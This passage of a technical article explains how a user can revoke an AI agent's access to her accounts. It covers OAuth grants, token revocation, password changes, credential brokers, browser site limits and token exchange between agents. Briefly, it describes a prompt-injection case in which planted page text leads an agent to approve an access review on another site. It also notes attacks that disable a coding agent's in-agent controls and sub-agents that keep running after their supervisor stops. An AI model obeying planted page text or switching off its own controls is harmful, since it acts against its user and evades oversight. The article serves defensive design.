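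Maya keeps her own access throughout, so the common claim is also too strong for a stored password. But she has to change the password and update every other program that uses it. Her sorting agent doesn't hold the password, so it loses access only if the provider ends all other sessions when the password changes. In that case she has to log it in again.

### The four arrangements compared

In this table, Maya uses each control from her own browser. The last column assumes that the provider lets her end one session at a time. If it doesn't, she may also have to log the sorting agent in again.

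| How the agent gets in | What the service receives | "Log out" | "Log out other devices" | "Change password" | The least Maya loses by removing the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into her browser | Her cookie, from her device | Stops both until she logs in again | Leaves the agent and ends the sorting agent's session | Leaves the agent, or stops both until she logs in again | Only the agent's help, if she turns it off in the browser |
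| Remote browser with copied cookies | Her cookie, from a second address | Stops both, or only Maya if the server keeps the session open | Leaves the agent and ends the sorting agent's session | Leaves the agent if the service spares her current session; otherwise stops both, and only she can log in again | Her current session, which she replaces by logging in again |
| Separate profile where she logged in | A separate cookie | Leaves the agent | Ends both agents' sessions | Ends the agent's session at some services | Nothing of her own |
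| Stored password | The password, then a separate cookie | Leaves the agent | Ends both agents' sessions, but the travel agent can log in again | Prevents new logins, but ends the open session only at some services | The old password, and time spent updating programs that use it |

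## Agents with their own grants and tokens

If Maya approved the travel agent on her mail provider's permission screen, the provider has a separate grant that it can cancel without affecting her login. This is the main argument for giving agents tokens, and it works well when an agent has its own grant. But OAuth keeps its records by client, and several agents may share one client.

### How the travel agent gets its tokens

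Before Maya does anything, the company behind the agent registers it with the provider as a client. The provider gives the company a public client identifier and usually a secret. Hardt calls a client confidential if it can keep such a secret, as a program on a company's servers can. A program installed on Maya's laptop is a public client, because anyone with a copy can extract a secret built into it.

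The rest of the process usually goes like this:

1. **Request.** The agent sends Maya's browser to the provider's authorization server, with its client identifier, the scopes it wants and an address to return to.
2. **Consent.** The server makes sure that it is dealing with Maya, by asking her to log in or by relying on a session she already has. It then shows her the permissions the agent wants.
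3. **Code.** If she agrees, the server records the grant and sends her browser back to the agent with a short-lived code. The standard recommends a limit of ten minutes and allows the client to use the code only once.
4. **Exchange.** The agent's server sends the code straight to the authorization server, along with its own client secret. It gets back an access token and usually a refresh token.
5. **Use.** The agent uses the access token to read and send mail, and renews it when it expires, after an hour in the standard's example.

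Only the code passes through Maya's browser. If someone presents the code a second time, the server must refuse it and should, where possible, revoke the tokens it issued for that code.

Maya's session is used only in the second step, to help establish who she is. After that, the provider has a session for her browser and a grant for the travel agent, and each keeps working without the other.

### What a revocation request does

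*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request a program uses to give up a token. The program sends the authorization server the token, its client credentials and, optionally, a hint about the token's type. The server checks the credentials and whether it issued the token to that client. If either check fails, it refuses the request. Otherwise it invalidates the token immediately, although the change may reach some of its machines later than others.

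The standard distinguishes what a server must do, what it should do unless it has a good reason not to, and what it may do:

| Situation | What the standard asks of the server |
|---|---|
| A client asks to revoke a refresh token | It must support this |
| A client asks to revoke an access token | It should support this |
| It has revoked a refresh token | It should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if it can revoke access tokens at all |
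| It has revoked an access token | It may revoke the refresh token too |
| It has revoked either | It may cancel the underlying grant, depending on its policy |

If the travel agent's operator sends only the access token for revocation, the standard allows the server to leave the refresh token working, and the agent can use it to get a new access token a moment later. Sending the refresh token is safer, though an access token already in use may still work until it expires.

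The server returns the same success code whether it has just revoked the token or the token was already invalid, since the token is unusable either way. If the server responds that it is unavailable, the client has to assume that the token still exists and try again. An agent that sends one request and ignores the response could tell Maya that it has disconnected when it hasn't.

None of this logs Maya out, because her session came from her own login. The request identifies a token that belongs to the agent's client, and it can affect only that token, the grant behind it, and the other tokens issued from that grant. The sorting agent is also unaffected if it has its own grant through another client.

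### Disconnecting in the agent and disconnecting at the provider

Maya can't send that request herself because it requires the token and the client's credentials, which are both on the operator's servers. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention that account owners may revoke grants too, but leave each service to decide how.

Many services have a settings page where users can revoke an app's access. Zoho's *Revoke OAuth tokens* describes how a user can do this by opening the list of connected apps in her account and clicking "Revoke Access", and how a program can do it by sending a request to a separate address. GitHub's *Reviewing your authorized OAuth apps* describes a similar page, with a button to revoke each app and another to revoke them all.

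Maya may therefore find two buttons that appear to do the same thing, one in the travel agent's settings and one in her mail account. The agent's button works only if its operator asks the provider to revoke the token. If the operator just deletes its copy of the token or stops using it, the grant remains. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed their revocation request partly so that a program could give up its access after a user uninstalls it, but many programs evidently don't send the request. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that some people who had deleted an app from their phone were surprised to learn that it could still access their Google account.

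The mail provider's button doesn't depend on the operator, so it is the better choice if Maya has stopped trusting that company. A possible advantage of the agent's own button is that the operator may know which of its agents holds which token, while the provider often doesn't.

### Four levels of revocation

"Revoke" can mean cancelling a single token or cutting off thousands of people. Elastic sells search and data-analysis software, and its Agent Builder lets outside AI programs use a customer's tools. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* distinguishes a client from a connection, which is one user's authorised link to that client. Revoking a connection cuts off only that user, who can reconnect by approving the client again. Revoking the client ends every connection through it, and nobody can use that client again.

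Suppose forty employees use the same AI program through one client, and one of them loses her laptop. An administrator can revoke her connection without affecting the other thirty-nine. Revoking the client would affect all forty, and someone would then have to create a new client and distribute its credentials. Before revoking a client, Elastic shows the number of active connections and requires the administrator to type the client's name.

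There is a smaller step below these two and, for the individual user, a more drastic one:

| What someone cancels | What stops working | Who else notices | A documented control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | That token | Nobody, but the program may have others | GitHub's request to delete an app token |
| One user's grant to one client | All the client's tokens for that user | Any other agent she runs through the same client | Revoking a connection at Elastic |
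| A whole client | The client's tokens for every user | All its other users | Revoking a client at Elastic |
| All of one user's grants | Every client's access to her account | All her other agents and programs | GitHub's "Revoke all" button |

Maya wants the second level, provided the travel agent is the only thing she uses through its client.

The third level is up to the provider or the agent's operator. *Revoking Access*, a guide for people who build OAuth services, says one reason to use it is that the provider has found an application to be compromised or malicious. Hardt observes that disabling a confidential client or changing its secret takes much less time than revoking a whole set of refresh tokens. A thief with stolen refresh tokens can't use them without the client's current secret. If the travel agent's operator announces a break-in, it should probably do this first, even though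 every customer's agent will stop working until the operator has fixed the problem.

The fourth level would also stop the sorting agent. GitHub's *Revoking your credentials* warns that its bulk option can't be undone and that any script or automated process using those credentials will break. Maya may also have to log in again in her own browser, because Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* says that when a user revokes her refresh tokens, Microsoft also revokes the sign-in cookies it lists.

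### Two agents behind one client

Suppose one company makes both of Maya's agents and has registered once with her mail provider. Each agent may well have its own token, but the provider's settings page is likely to show one entry for the company, and revoking it stops both agents. Maya then has much the same problem as someone whose two programs share a password, except that her own login still works.

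Whether the company can do better depends on the provider's software. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for OAuth authorizations* gives an app's owner one request to delete a single token and another to delete a user's whole grant to the app, along with all its tokens. A company that tracks which agent has which token could use the first request to offer Maya a separate switch for each agent. It couldn't do this with the standard request on a server that works as described in Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint*, because revoking any one token ends every token the client has for that user and deletes the stored authorization. Both designs fit the 2013 standard, which lets the server's policy determine whether revoking one token also ends related tokens and the authorization.

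Permissions granted for different agents can also combine in one client. Authlete's *Grant Management for OAuth 2.0* explains that a user may approve the same client several times for different things, and the privileges accumulate. If Maya let the company read her mail for the sorting agent and later let it send mail for the travel agent, its client can now do both. Switching off the travel agent inside the company's app doesn't necessarily revoke the client's permission to send.

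Agents that share a client can also disconnect each other unintentionally by exceeding a token limit. Google allows 100 refresh tokens per account for each client, and the next one silently invalidates the oldest. Formstack's *Google Account Token Limitations* shows that ordinary use can reach this limit, because each link between an online form and a Google product uses a token. Five forms with four links each use twenty tokens, and the 101st link breaks the first. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* gives a much lower limit of ten tokens for each combination of user, app and scope. If a company gave each of Maya's agents its own GitHub token with the same scopes, adding an eleventh agent would disconnect the first.

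### An agent with another program's token

An agent can also use a token that the provider issued to another program. Hardt notes that some platforms may protect an installed program's tokens from other programs on the same device, which implies that others may not. If the travel agent runs on Maya's laptop and picks up the token of her desktop mail program, its requests will appear to the provider to come from the mail program. The settings page will have no line for the agent. Revoking the mail program's access stops both, and when Maya signs in to the mail program again, the agent can pick up the new token.

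Companies sometimes let programs share sign-ins. Microsoft's Family of Client IDs, for example, lets someone who is already signed in to one Office app on a phone sign in to a second without an interactive login. This is convenient for ordinary apps from one company, but it would be a problem if one of them were an agent that its user wanted to remove, because the agent would get its access through another program's session.

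Maya's remedy is much like the one for an agent in her own browser. She has to stop the agent on the laptop, revoke the mail program's grant in case the agent kept a copy of the token, and then sign in to the mail program again. Delegated tokens don't solve the problem here because the provider issued a valid token to the mail program, not to the agent.

### Giving each agent its own identity

The obvious fix is to register each agent as a separate client. The travel agent then gets its own permission screen, its own grant and its own entry in Maya's settings. Similarly, when a program's parts have different security arrangements, Hardt recommends that the developer register each part separately unless the authorization server supports such programs or gives other guidance.

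Separate grants take work to set up and maintain, however. Registering a client commonly requires a form with return addresses and details such as a name, description and logo. Each confidential client also has a secret that its operator must store, protect and replace from time to time. Maya has to approve each agent separately, and the agents need names she can recognise, because five entries all called "Assistant" would help her little more than a single entry.

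Providers' limits also make separate grants harder to maintain. Google caps the total number of refresh tokens an account can have across all clients, and suggests that people who need to authorise many programs or devices keep to 15 or 20 clients per account. If someone builds her own agent and leaves its Google project in "Testing" status, its refresh tokens will usually expire after seven days. This limits how long a forgotten experiment keeps its access, but she also has to approve the agent again every week to keep using it.

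Even when the travel agent has its own registration, Maya may run two copies of it, one for holidays and one for work, that use the same client. Grant Management, the extension that Authlete describes, gives each grant an identifier so that the client can look up, combine or revoke particular grants. The agent's company could then hold two grants from Maya under one registration and cancel only one. The provider has to support the extension, and unless its settings page also shows the grants separately, Maya still depends on the company to cancel the right one.

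The numbers are much larger in business. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of company systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human one, before most firms had given their agents identities of their own. They also distinguish an agent, which is a particular configuration of a model, from a workload, which is one running copy of that agent. A single agent may run as thousands of workloads. A system called SPIFFE can give each workload a short-lived certificate without anyone enrolling it by hand. But the certificate proves only which workload is making a request, not that Maya let it read her mail, so the service still needs a grant and a way to link it to the certificate.

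### What scopes can and can't do

A scope limits the harm an agent can do before anyone revokes its access. If the travel agent's token covers only Maya's calendar, the agent can't answer the hotel. But two agents may hold identical scopes, and an agent can keep using a narrow token for whatever its scope allows if nobody cancels it.

They are also coarse. The provider decides what scopes exist, and the client picks from the list. One permission that Balash and colleagues found in people's accounts was "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail". A travel agent that needs to answer airlines and hotels doesn't need most of that. The researchers also reported that Google's settings page let people remove an app but not reduce its permissions, which 27 participants wanted to do. Google's current documentation tells developers to expect some users to grant only some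 of the requested permissions. This helps when Maya approves the agent, but if the settings page still works as it did in 2021, she can't later change "read and send" to "read".

People seem to want finer limits. *OAuthHub* (2026) proposes a local hub that gives an app only the data it needs. In a survey about three apps (Zoom, Uber and Notability), at least 91% of participants understood that the usual permissions gave each app full access to the relevant data, and over 40% were more inclined to refuse them. Participants were more willing to approve the restricted versions. They rated what they would do on a five-point scale, though, and people who want an app to work may behave differently.

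*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested finer-grained permissions with users. Its system, ConLeash, sits between an agent and its tools and lets the user approve an action within stated limits, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. Sixteen people working through nine tasks chose a limited permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. The difference is large, though the sample is small. ConLeash also allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions without asking, because an earlier decision already covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

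Even a well-chosen limit wouldn't have stopped the travel agent from sending its reply to the hotel. Maya wanted it to write to hotels, and any scope that allows replies to hotels would have allowed that one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. It recommends that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for, but OAuth records only what the agent may do.

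### When Maya changes her password or logs out

People worried about an agent may change their password out of habit. Whether this ends the agent's grant depends on the service, and two of the largest have different rules.

At Google, whether a password change revokes a token depends on what the token is for. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that a new password revokes both the access tokens and the refresh tokens of apps that use mail scopes. Winser and Chun (2016), in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*, announced that the rule would apply to business accounts from October 2016. But scripts built on Google's own Apps Script platform keep their access to mail. Programs that already have a connection open through IMAP, an older mail protocol, also keep access until their access token expires, usually after an hour. Nylas'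 *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid* says that a grant for the calendar alone survives a password change.

Microsoft's rule depends on how the program got its token and what kind of client it is:

| After the user changes her password | What happens to the agent's tokens |
|---|---|
| Google, agent with access to mail | Revoked, with the exceptions above |
| Google, agent with access to the calendar only | Continue |
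| Microsoft, public client, token obtained with the password | Revoked |
| Microsoft, public client, token obtained without the password | Continue |
| Microsoft, confidential client | Continue |

If Maya's mail is with Google, changing her password will probably stop the travel agent, but it will stop the sorting agent too. If her mail is with Microsoft and both agents run on their makers' servers as confidential clients, changing her password will stop neither agent. In both cases she is better off revoking the travel agent's grant directly.

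Whether resetting a user's password revokes tokens can even depend on which page an administrator uses. Tokens held by confidential clients survive a reset in Microsoft's Azure portal, but Microsoft revokes them if the reset is done in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre. An administrator trying to contain a misbehaving agent might easily not know this.

Logging out does even less. In Microsoft's table, three of the five kinds of credential survive a single sign-out, and NIST also warns that a token can outlast the session. Removing the user may not be enough either. Elastic tells administrators that deleting a user from the company's identity provider, the system that handles employees' logins, doesn't revoke her connections, so they have to revoke them by hand when she leaves. Cutting off an agent that shares its user's password also locks out the user, but an agent with its own connection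 can keep its access after the user is removed.

### Whether people revoke access

A separate off switch for each agent helps only users who check the list of connected agents. The best evidence on this predates today's agents. Balash and colleagues surveyed Google users in spring 2021 and had 214 of them install a browser extension that read the list of apps connected to their accounts. Two thirds had at least one third-party app with access beyond sign-in. Those users had six such apps on average, though half had three or fewer and one had 49. The oldest permission was almost seven years old.

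Of the 143 people with such apps, 80% said they rarely or never reviewed them. A third couldn't remember authorising at least one of the apps the researchers showed them, and about half hadn't realised that at least one had access to their account data. After seeing the list, 43% wanted to remove at least one app. The odds of wanting to remove an app were about one-sixth as high if the person had used it in the past month.

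About half of the participants said they would change their settings afterwards. The study didn't check whether they did, and people tend to do less than they tell researchers they will. The sample was also young and came from an online panel. Still, the basic finding, that people keep unwanted apps because they forget about them, is easy to believe.

The 2026 studies of agents deal mostly with how people grant permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* comes closest to addressing what happens afterward. Its participants, who work with software for a living, watched an agent more or less closely depending on the risk of the task and how much they trusted the agent, but also on how much time they had and how tired they were. Other people are probably no more diligent about checking a settings page they have no daily reason to open.

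Showing when an app was last active can help. Balash and colleagues noted that Google's page didn't show this in 2021, while *Listing Authorizations* describes a GitHub page that does. Services can also end unused access automatically. GitHub, for example, revokes tokens that have gone unused for a year. OAuth itself doesn't require this. In *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, a proposal to extend the standard, Watson (2026) points out that OAuth 2.0 has no binding language on expiration.

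Measures triggered by disuse work for an app that sits idle after its owner loses interest. They work badly for agents, which can stay active without their user, and an inactivity limit may never end an agent's session for the same reason. If Maya forgets about the travel agent, it may still appear to the mail provider to be one of her most heavily used programs. Asking her to reapprove each agent after a fixed time would bring it to her attention. In the 2021 survey, 59% of participants were willing to do that once a year and another 29% once a month. But the sorting agent would need approval on the same schedule, and would stop filing her mail if she missed the reminder.

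## Separating an agent where a site offers only a login page

Maya's travel agent also has to use sites that have no permission screen. The hotel chain, for example, offers only a login page, so the agent needs access to her account to see or cancel her booking.

Sites that offer only a login page are common. *DelegaTEE* (Matetic, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) observed that most online services offer limited ways to delegate access, if any, usually for business or regulatory reasons. Even software written for agents often lacks OAuth. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to tools. Of these, 88% needed a credential, but only 8.5% used OAuth.

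Maya can still give the agent access that she can revoke without losing her own. The agent could have its own account, work through a program that holds her password, or use a browser that limits where it can act.

### A second account

Some services let one account holder share access with another. A mail provider may let Maya name a delegate who can read and answer her mail, business software may sell extra staff seats, and a phone company may accept an authorised user. If the agent signs in as the delegate, it has its own login and sessions, so Maya can remove it by ending the sharing, without changing her own password or signing herself out.

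Ending the sharing removes less access than closing the agent's account. If Ben has also shared his mailbox with that account, the agent can still read his mail after Maya stops sharing hers.

A second account is useful only if the service can link it to the first. Without that link, an agent that opens its own account with a hotel chain won't see the user's bookings. The terms of service may also prevent the agent from using a second account. A loyalty scheme might allow only one account per person or forbid members to share theirs, and a sharing feature meant for relatives or employees may not permit software.

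Microsoft lets an organisation give an agent its own user account in Entra, Microsoft's directory service, partly because some interfaces accept only users. The account can have a mailbox and take part in chats, but it can't have a password or a passkey (a login key stored on a person's device). The agent signs in with a token issued to its agent identity, a separate entry in the directory. Each agent identity can have only one such account, and the link is permanent.

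An administrator can therefore stop one agent without affecting anyone else's login. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, she selects the agent in a list and clicks "Disable". The directory then stops issuing tokens to that agent but keeps its record. The agent's user account depends on those tokens, so it should no longer be able to sign in either. A broader policy can block every agent that acts as a user in the organisation. Microsoft recommends running such policies in report-only mode first to see what they would block.

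The list of agent identities may not include every agent. Some agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools appear in the directory as ordinary applications, so an administrator may have to look for a misbehaving agent among those applications.

A directory account can also gain access that nobody meant to give it. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) describes a test in which a rule that put all member users in a group also matched an agent's account. The agent would inherit the group's access unless an administrator added a condition to exclude it. A partial revocation that removed only the agent's direct permissions would leave the inherited ones in place.

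Price may also be an obstacle. Microsoft notes that an agent's account often needs a licence before it can have resources such as a mailbox. *Licensing Agent Id* (2026), an independent record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Microsoft's Agent 365 requires a licence for each user. *Howto Target Agent Identities* (2026), from the same tracker, shows that Microsoft now requires an Agent 365 licence for access policies aimed at agents, where it previously required a more general directory licence.

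A site could avoid the second account by giving Maya's existing account a separate credential for the agent. In Ganesan's design, a protected program outside the agent creates a cryptographic key for a single site. Maya uses her passkey to sign a statement of what the agent may do, and the site stores the agent's public key as a credential it can revoke separately. A counter must rise with every use, and if it doesn't, the site assumes someone has copied the key and revokes it. Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation, and the hotel chain would have to adopt the design before Maya could use it.

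### A broker that keeps the password

A credential broker needs no help from the site. It is a program that holds the real credential and makes requests for an agent that never sees it. It works like this:

1. Maya gives the broker her hotel password, and the broker logs in and keeps the session cookie.
2. The broker gives the agent a handle, a reference that means something to the broker but that the hotel site wouldn't accept.
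3. To cancel a booking, the agent sends the broker the handle and a description of the action.
4. The broker checks that the handle is still valid and that Maya has allowed the action.
5. The broker sends the request to the hotel with her cookie attached, then passes the result back without the cookie.

If Maya revokes the handle, the broker refuses the agent's next request. Her password, her own session and any handles she has given to other agents still work. Unlike the hotel, the broker keeps a separate record for each agent.

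The hotel's records attribute the agent's actions to Maya, and the hotel can't block the agent alone. If its fraud team notices something odd, it can end the broker's session or lock her account, but locking the account shuts her out too. Maya can use the broker to turn off the agent and keep her own access.

Matetic and colleagues built a broker for people who wanted to share an account. It ran in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that other software on the same machine can't read. The account's owner gave the enclave her password and a set of limits. In one example, a conference organiser lets an assistant read and answer only messages about the conference, but not delete anything.

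For websites, the enclave logged in and relayed every page. It encrypted the site's cookies before passing them to the other person's browser, so that the person couldn't use the session elsewhere. A small page took 64.3 milliseconds through the broker, compared with 5.0 directly, and a 15.7-megabyte page took 432.2, compared with 202.6. The delay on ordinary pages would matter little to an agent.

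Keeping the broker working is harder. Matetic and colleagues had to write a separate module for each use and expected to maintain it as sites changed. The broker could answer an emailed check if the owner gave it access to her email, but not a phone challenge. A login from an unfamiliar country might trigger a fraud alert. Some sites allow only one session at a time, so a bank customer might be unable to log in while her delegate was using the account. The researchers suggest letting the owner interrupt the delegate's session. They also acknowledge that their system can help people break a site's terms of use, since it is designed to make the delegate look like the owner.

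### When revoking the handle is enough

Revoking a handle works only if the agent has never obtained the password, the cookie or an open session. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists "mediated use" among the conditions such designs depend on, meaning that the agent has to go through the broker. An agent with a copy of the cookie can go straight to the hotel's site without the broker detecting it.

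The agent could get a copy of the password or cookie in several ways. Maya may have typed the password into a chat with it before she set up the broker. The broker may pass on the site's cookie along with a page. If both programs run on her laptop with the same privileges, the agent may be able to read the broker's files. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the broker must sit outside every component that the model's output can steer, including the agent's tools and memory.

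A permitted action may also create a new credential. If the broker lets the agent open any account settings page, the agent could change the password or create an access key and read it off the screen. A broker that allows only "view booking" and "cancel booking" avoids this, but someone has to define those actions for each site.

The broker is also a target. Ganesan points out that secrets kept in vaults and proxies are still bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If an intruder copies Maya's password from the broker, revoking every handle won't help, so she has to change the password at the hotel and end the open sessions.

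### Why a password manager is different

A password manager can also keep a password from an agent, but it usually acts only at the login page. It fills in the form, the site sets a cookie, and the agent continues in a logged-in browser. After that, the agent's requests don't pass through the password manager.

Suppose Maya lets the agent use her saved hotel login and later withdraws that permission. The agent can't use the saved password to log in again, but it can keep working until its current session ends.

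With a broker, the agent needs permission for every request, so withdrawing permission takes effect at the next request. A product that promises "the model never sees your password" may still give the agent the session cookie after login.

### Tests of broker designs

Few of these designs have had much testing. The best-tested, *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), is a broker for agents that call programming interfaces, and it doesn't handle login pages. It stores the user's credentials and gives the agent a session token that only MiniScope accepts. When the agent makes a request, MiniScope checks the user's permissions and replaces the token with the real credential.

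Before the agent starts, it submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make. MiniScope then looks for the narrowest permissions that cover the plan. This isn't always obvious, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods work with more than one scope. Details of a calendar, for example, are available with read-only access to everything or with read-only access to calendars alone. MiniScope gives each scope v a cost, cost(v), equal to the number of methods it allows. It sets x(v) to 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't, then minimises

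Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that the selected scopes cover every call. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. If two sets of permissions cost the same, the user may see only one of them.

MiniScope lets the user refuse a permission or allow it once, for the session, or always. It discards session permissions when the session ends. To revoke a permanent permission, the user edits the stored entry, much as she would change an app's permissions on a phone.

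Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra time compared with an agent without controls | 1–6% |
| Time for tasks across several applications | 5.23 seconds with MiniScope, 20.50 when a language model chose the permissions |
| Requests that needed the user's confirmation, in a three-month Gmail simulation | 18–60%, depending on the user's habits |

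The time figures exclude the time users take to decide. The Gmail simulation also replaced real users with fixed rules, such as always choosing "Allow once", or with a language model. Asking for confirmation on 60% of requests would probably lead many people to click "Always allow", which would leave more permissions to revoke later.

Zhu and colleagues also used their method to check the permissions that existing products requested. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 methods when its advertised functions needed 32. It was one of six connectors across ChatGPT and Claude that requested more than they needed. These were 2025 versions and may have changed since.

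MiniScope should refuse a request once the user has removed the permission, but its tests didn't cover revocation, including how quickly it takes effect or what happens to a task already under way. The paper leaves agents that use web pages to future work.

Yu and colleagues designed their system for a wider range of secrets and tied approval to particular actions. The agent's handle "names an enrolled credential but confers no authority". Maya would see the proposed action and approve it with a passkey, and the broker would carry out only that action. She could also approve a whole class of actions in advance, with a time limit and a maximum number of uses. If she approves each action separately, she has little to revoke, because she can stop approving.

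In the test, a request through the broker took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct one. Both programs ran on one machine and software stood in for the passkey device, so the result shows that the cryptography is fast, but not how long a person would take to read and approve a cancellation.

Other designs have less evidence behind them. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype broker for web requests and remote server logins, and a plan for evaluating it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker for healthcare AI agents that runs beside each agent and limits the rate, size and destination of its requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the broker but can't read the keys.

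That protects Maya's password, but a hijacked agent could still cancel her booking if the broker allows cancellations. MiniScope has the same limitation, since it doesn't stop misuse within permissions the user has already granted.

### Limits set by the browser

Maya could also let the agent work in her logged-in browser and restrict the sites it can use. The browser can distinguish her clicks from the agent's, which the hotel site can't do, so it can block only the agent's clicks on that site. If she withdraws the agent's permission for the site, she stays logged in and loses only the agent's help there.

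Such limits matter most for agents installed as browser extensions. *Mind the Web* (2025) points out that these agents can reach the user's active sessions, whereas agents in a clean or remote browser usually start without her logins.

Chrome sets limits of this kind for each task. Parker describes a design with one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate check determines whether a new site is relevant to the task. The first version, in December 2025, tracked only the second list. Chrome also prompts the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. Maya doesn't fully manage these permissions herself, because Chrome determines which sites a task needs, but she can refuse when prompted or stop the task.

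Limiting an agent to a list of sites doesn't separate reading a booking from cancelling it. *ceLLMate* (2025) proposes finer limits, enforced on browser requests. The position of a click reveals little about its effect, but the resulting request may show that it is a purchase or an update. The system checks requests in a browser session reserved for the agent and blocks those that break the rules for the task. It needs no changes to the agent, but someone has to work out what each site's requests mean.

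Browser limits can contain an agent that has followed malicious instructions on a page. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a user asking an agent to summarize a billing update. Text planted on the page tells the agent to clear an "access review" on another site by accepting the default option. The second site would treat the click as the user's own. A browser that kept the agent off that site would prevent this, unless the task needed both sites.

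The limits have to be enforced outside the agent. Ganesan describes attacks on coding agents whose controls ran inside the agent, where files in a software project could switch them off. Chrome keeps web page content away from the checks that control which sites the agent may use. Those checks can still make mistakes because they rely on a model to judge whether a new site is relevant.

These limits depend on the browser's maker, and the hotel cannot see them. An update can change them, and they apply only in that browser. If the agent's operator has a copy of Maya's cookie on a remote machine, blocking the hotel site in her own browser has no effect on that copy.

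### Choosing between them

| Arrangement | Who can revoke | What Maya loses | If an attacker takes over the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second account | Maya, an administrator or the service | Nothing of her own, though she may have paid for the account | The attacker can use whatever she shared, until someone removes or disables the account |
| Broker | Maya, or whoever runs the broker | Nothing, unless the agent has obtained her password or session | The attacker can request any permitted action until she revokes the handle |
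| Browser limits | Maya, using the controls the browser's maker provides | The agent's help on the blocked site | The attacker can act as Maya on permitted sites, and the limits no longer help if a cookie leaves the browser |

A second account is usually the best choice where the service offers one, because the service itself can refuse the agent. For the hotel chain, Maya would have to choose between a broker and browser limits. A broker can restrict the agent to viewing and cancelling bookings, but she would need one that supports the hotel's site. Browser limits are easier to set up if her browser already has them, but they may still let the agent do anything on the site that she can.

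If the travel agent's operator also runs the broker, a break-in at that company could expose both the agent and the stored password, leaving Maya no better off than if she had given the agent her password directly. A broker on her own device, or one run by another company, would at least protect the password from that break-in.

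## Revoking agents that pass access to other agents

To arrange a hotel, the travel agent Maya approved might use another company's agent that handles only hotel bookings. This hotel agent has to read the hotel's messages in Maya's mailbox, so the travel agent passes on part of its access. Maya may never have heard of the hotel agent. If she revokes the travel agent's access, she would probably expect the hotel agent's access to end too, but the standard method of passing on access doesn't guarantee this.

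### How token exchange works

The standard method is token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. Under the rules that Jones and colleagues set out, Maya's travel agent could get a token for the hotel agent like this:

1. The travel agent sends two tokens to the mail provider's authorization server. The subject token represents Maya, the person the work is for. The actor token identifies the hotel agent, which will do the work.
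2. In the same request, the travel agent names the service where the hotel agent will use the new token and asks for a scope, such as reading mail but not sending it.
3. The server checks both tokens. The subject token may contain a field called "may_act", which names who may act for Maya, and the server can refuse the request if the field doesn't name the hotel agent.
4. The server returns a new token, called the issued token, and the travel agent passes it to the hotel agent.

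The main part of the issued token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "scope": "read_mail",
  "act": {
    "sub": "hotel-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here "sub" is short for subject. The outer "act" field names the current actor, and the nested one names the previous actor. The actor token is optional. If the travel agent leaves it out, the new token names only Maya, and the hotel agent impersonates her.

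Although the token contains all three names, the standard requires the mail service to base its decision only on the outer fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. If Maya revokes the travel agent by blocking "travel-agent", the block doesn't apply to the hotel agent's token, because that token's current actor is "hotel-agent".

### Revoking the first token

Jones and colleagues state that an exchange "does not create a tight linkage between the input and output tokens". Suppose the hotel agent receives a one-hour token at noon, and Maya revokes the travel agent's token at 12:10. Unless the provider links the two tokens itself, the hotel agent can still read her mail until one o'clock. Jones and colleagues say that passing on a revocation may be desirable, but they leave it to each implementation or deployment.

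A refresh token could extend the access much further. Servers don't typically issue one in an exchange, but the standard allows it when a program needs to keep working after the original credential is no longer valid. An agent that works overnight could well qualify. If the hotel agent received a refresh token this way, it would have a credential meant to outlast the travel agent's.

In Keycloak, an open-source login and authorization server, revoking an access token doesn't revoke another access token that a program obtained in exchange for it, according to *Configuring and using token exchange*. Keycloak's developers considered the overhead of tracking exchanged tokens too great, and they tell administrators to keep access tokens short-lived. The token in their example lasts 300 seconds.

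If a program exchanged the first access token for a refresh token, revoking the first token does end the refresh token and any tokens that came from it. It also ends every other refresh token that the receiving program holds in the same user session. If the hotel agent were handling two bookings for Maya in one session, revoking access for one could stop both. Administrators have to switch on refresh tokens for exchanges, so in a default installation, revoking the first token doesn't end the tokens obtained from it.

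Even cancelling the second token directly hasn't always worked. Red Hat's *Cannot revoke access token generated by Standard Token Exchange* records a bug in Keycloak 26.4.0 that made revocation requests fail for exchanged access tokens. A later version may have fixed it.

### What a cascade needs

Maya needs cascade revocation, which ends a permission and everything derived from it. Closing the travel agent's program is not enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when someone terminates a supervising agent, the sub-agents it launched can keep running unnoticed, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them.

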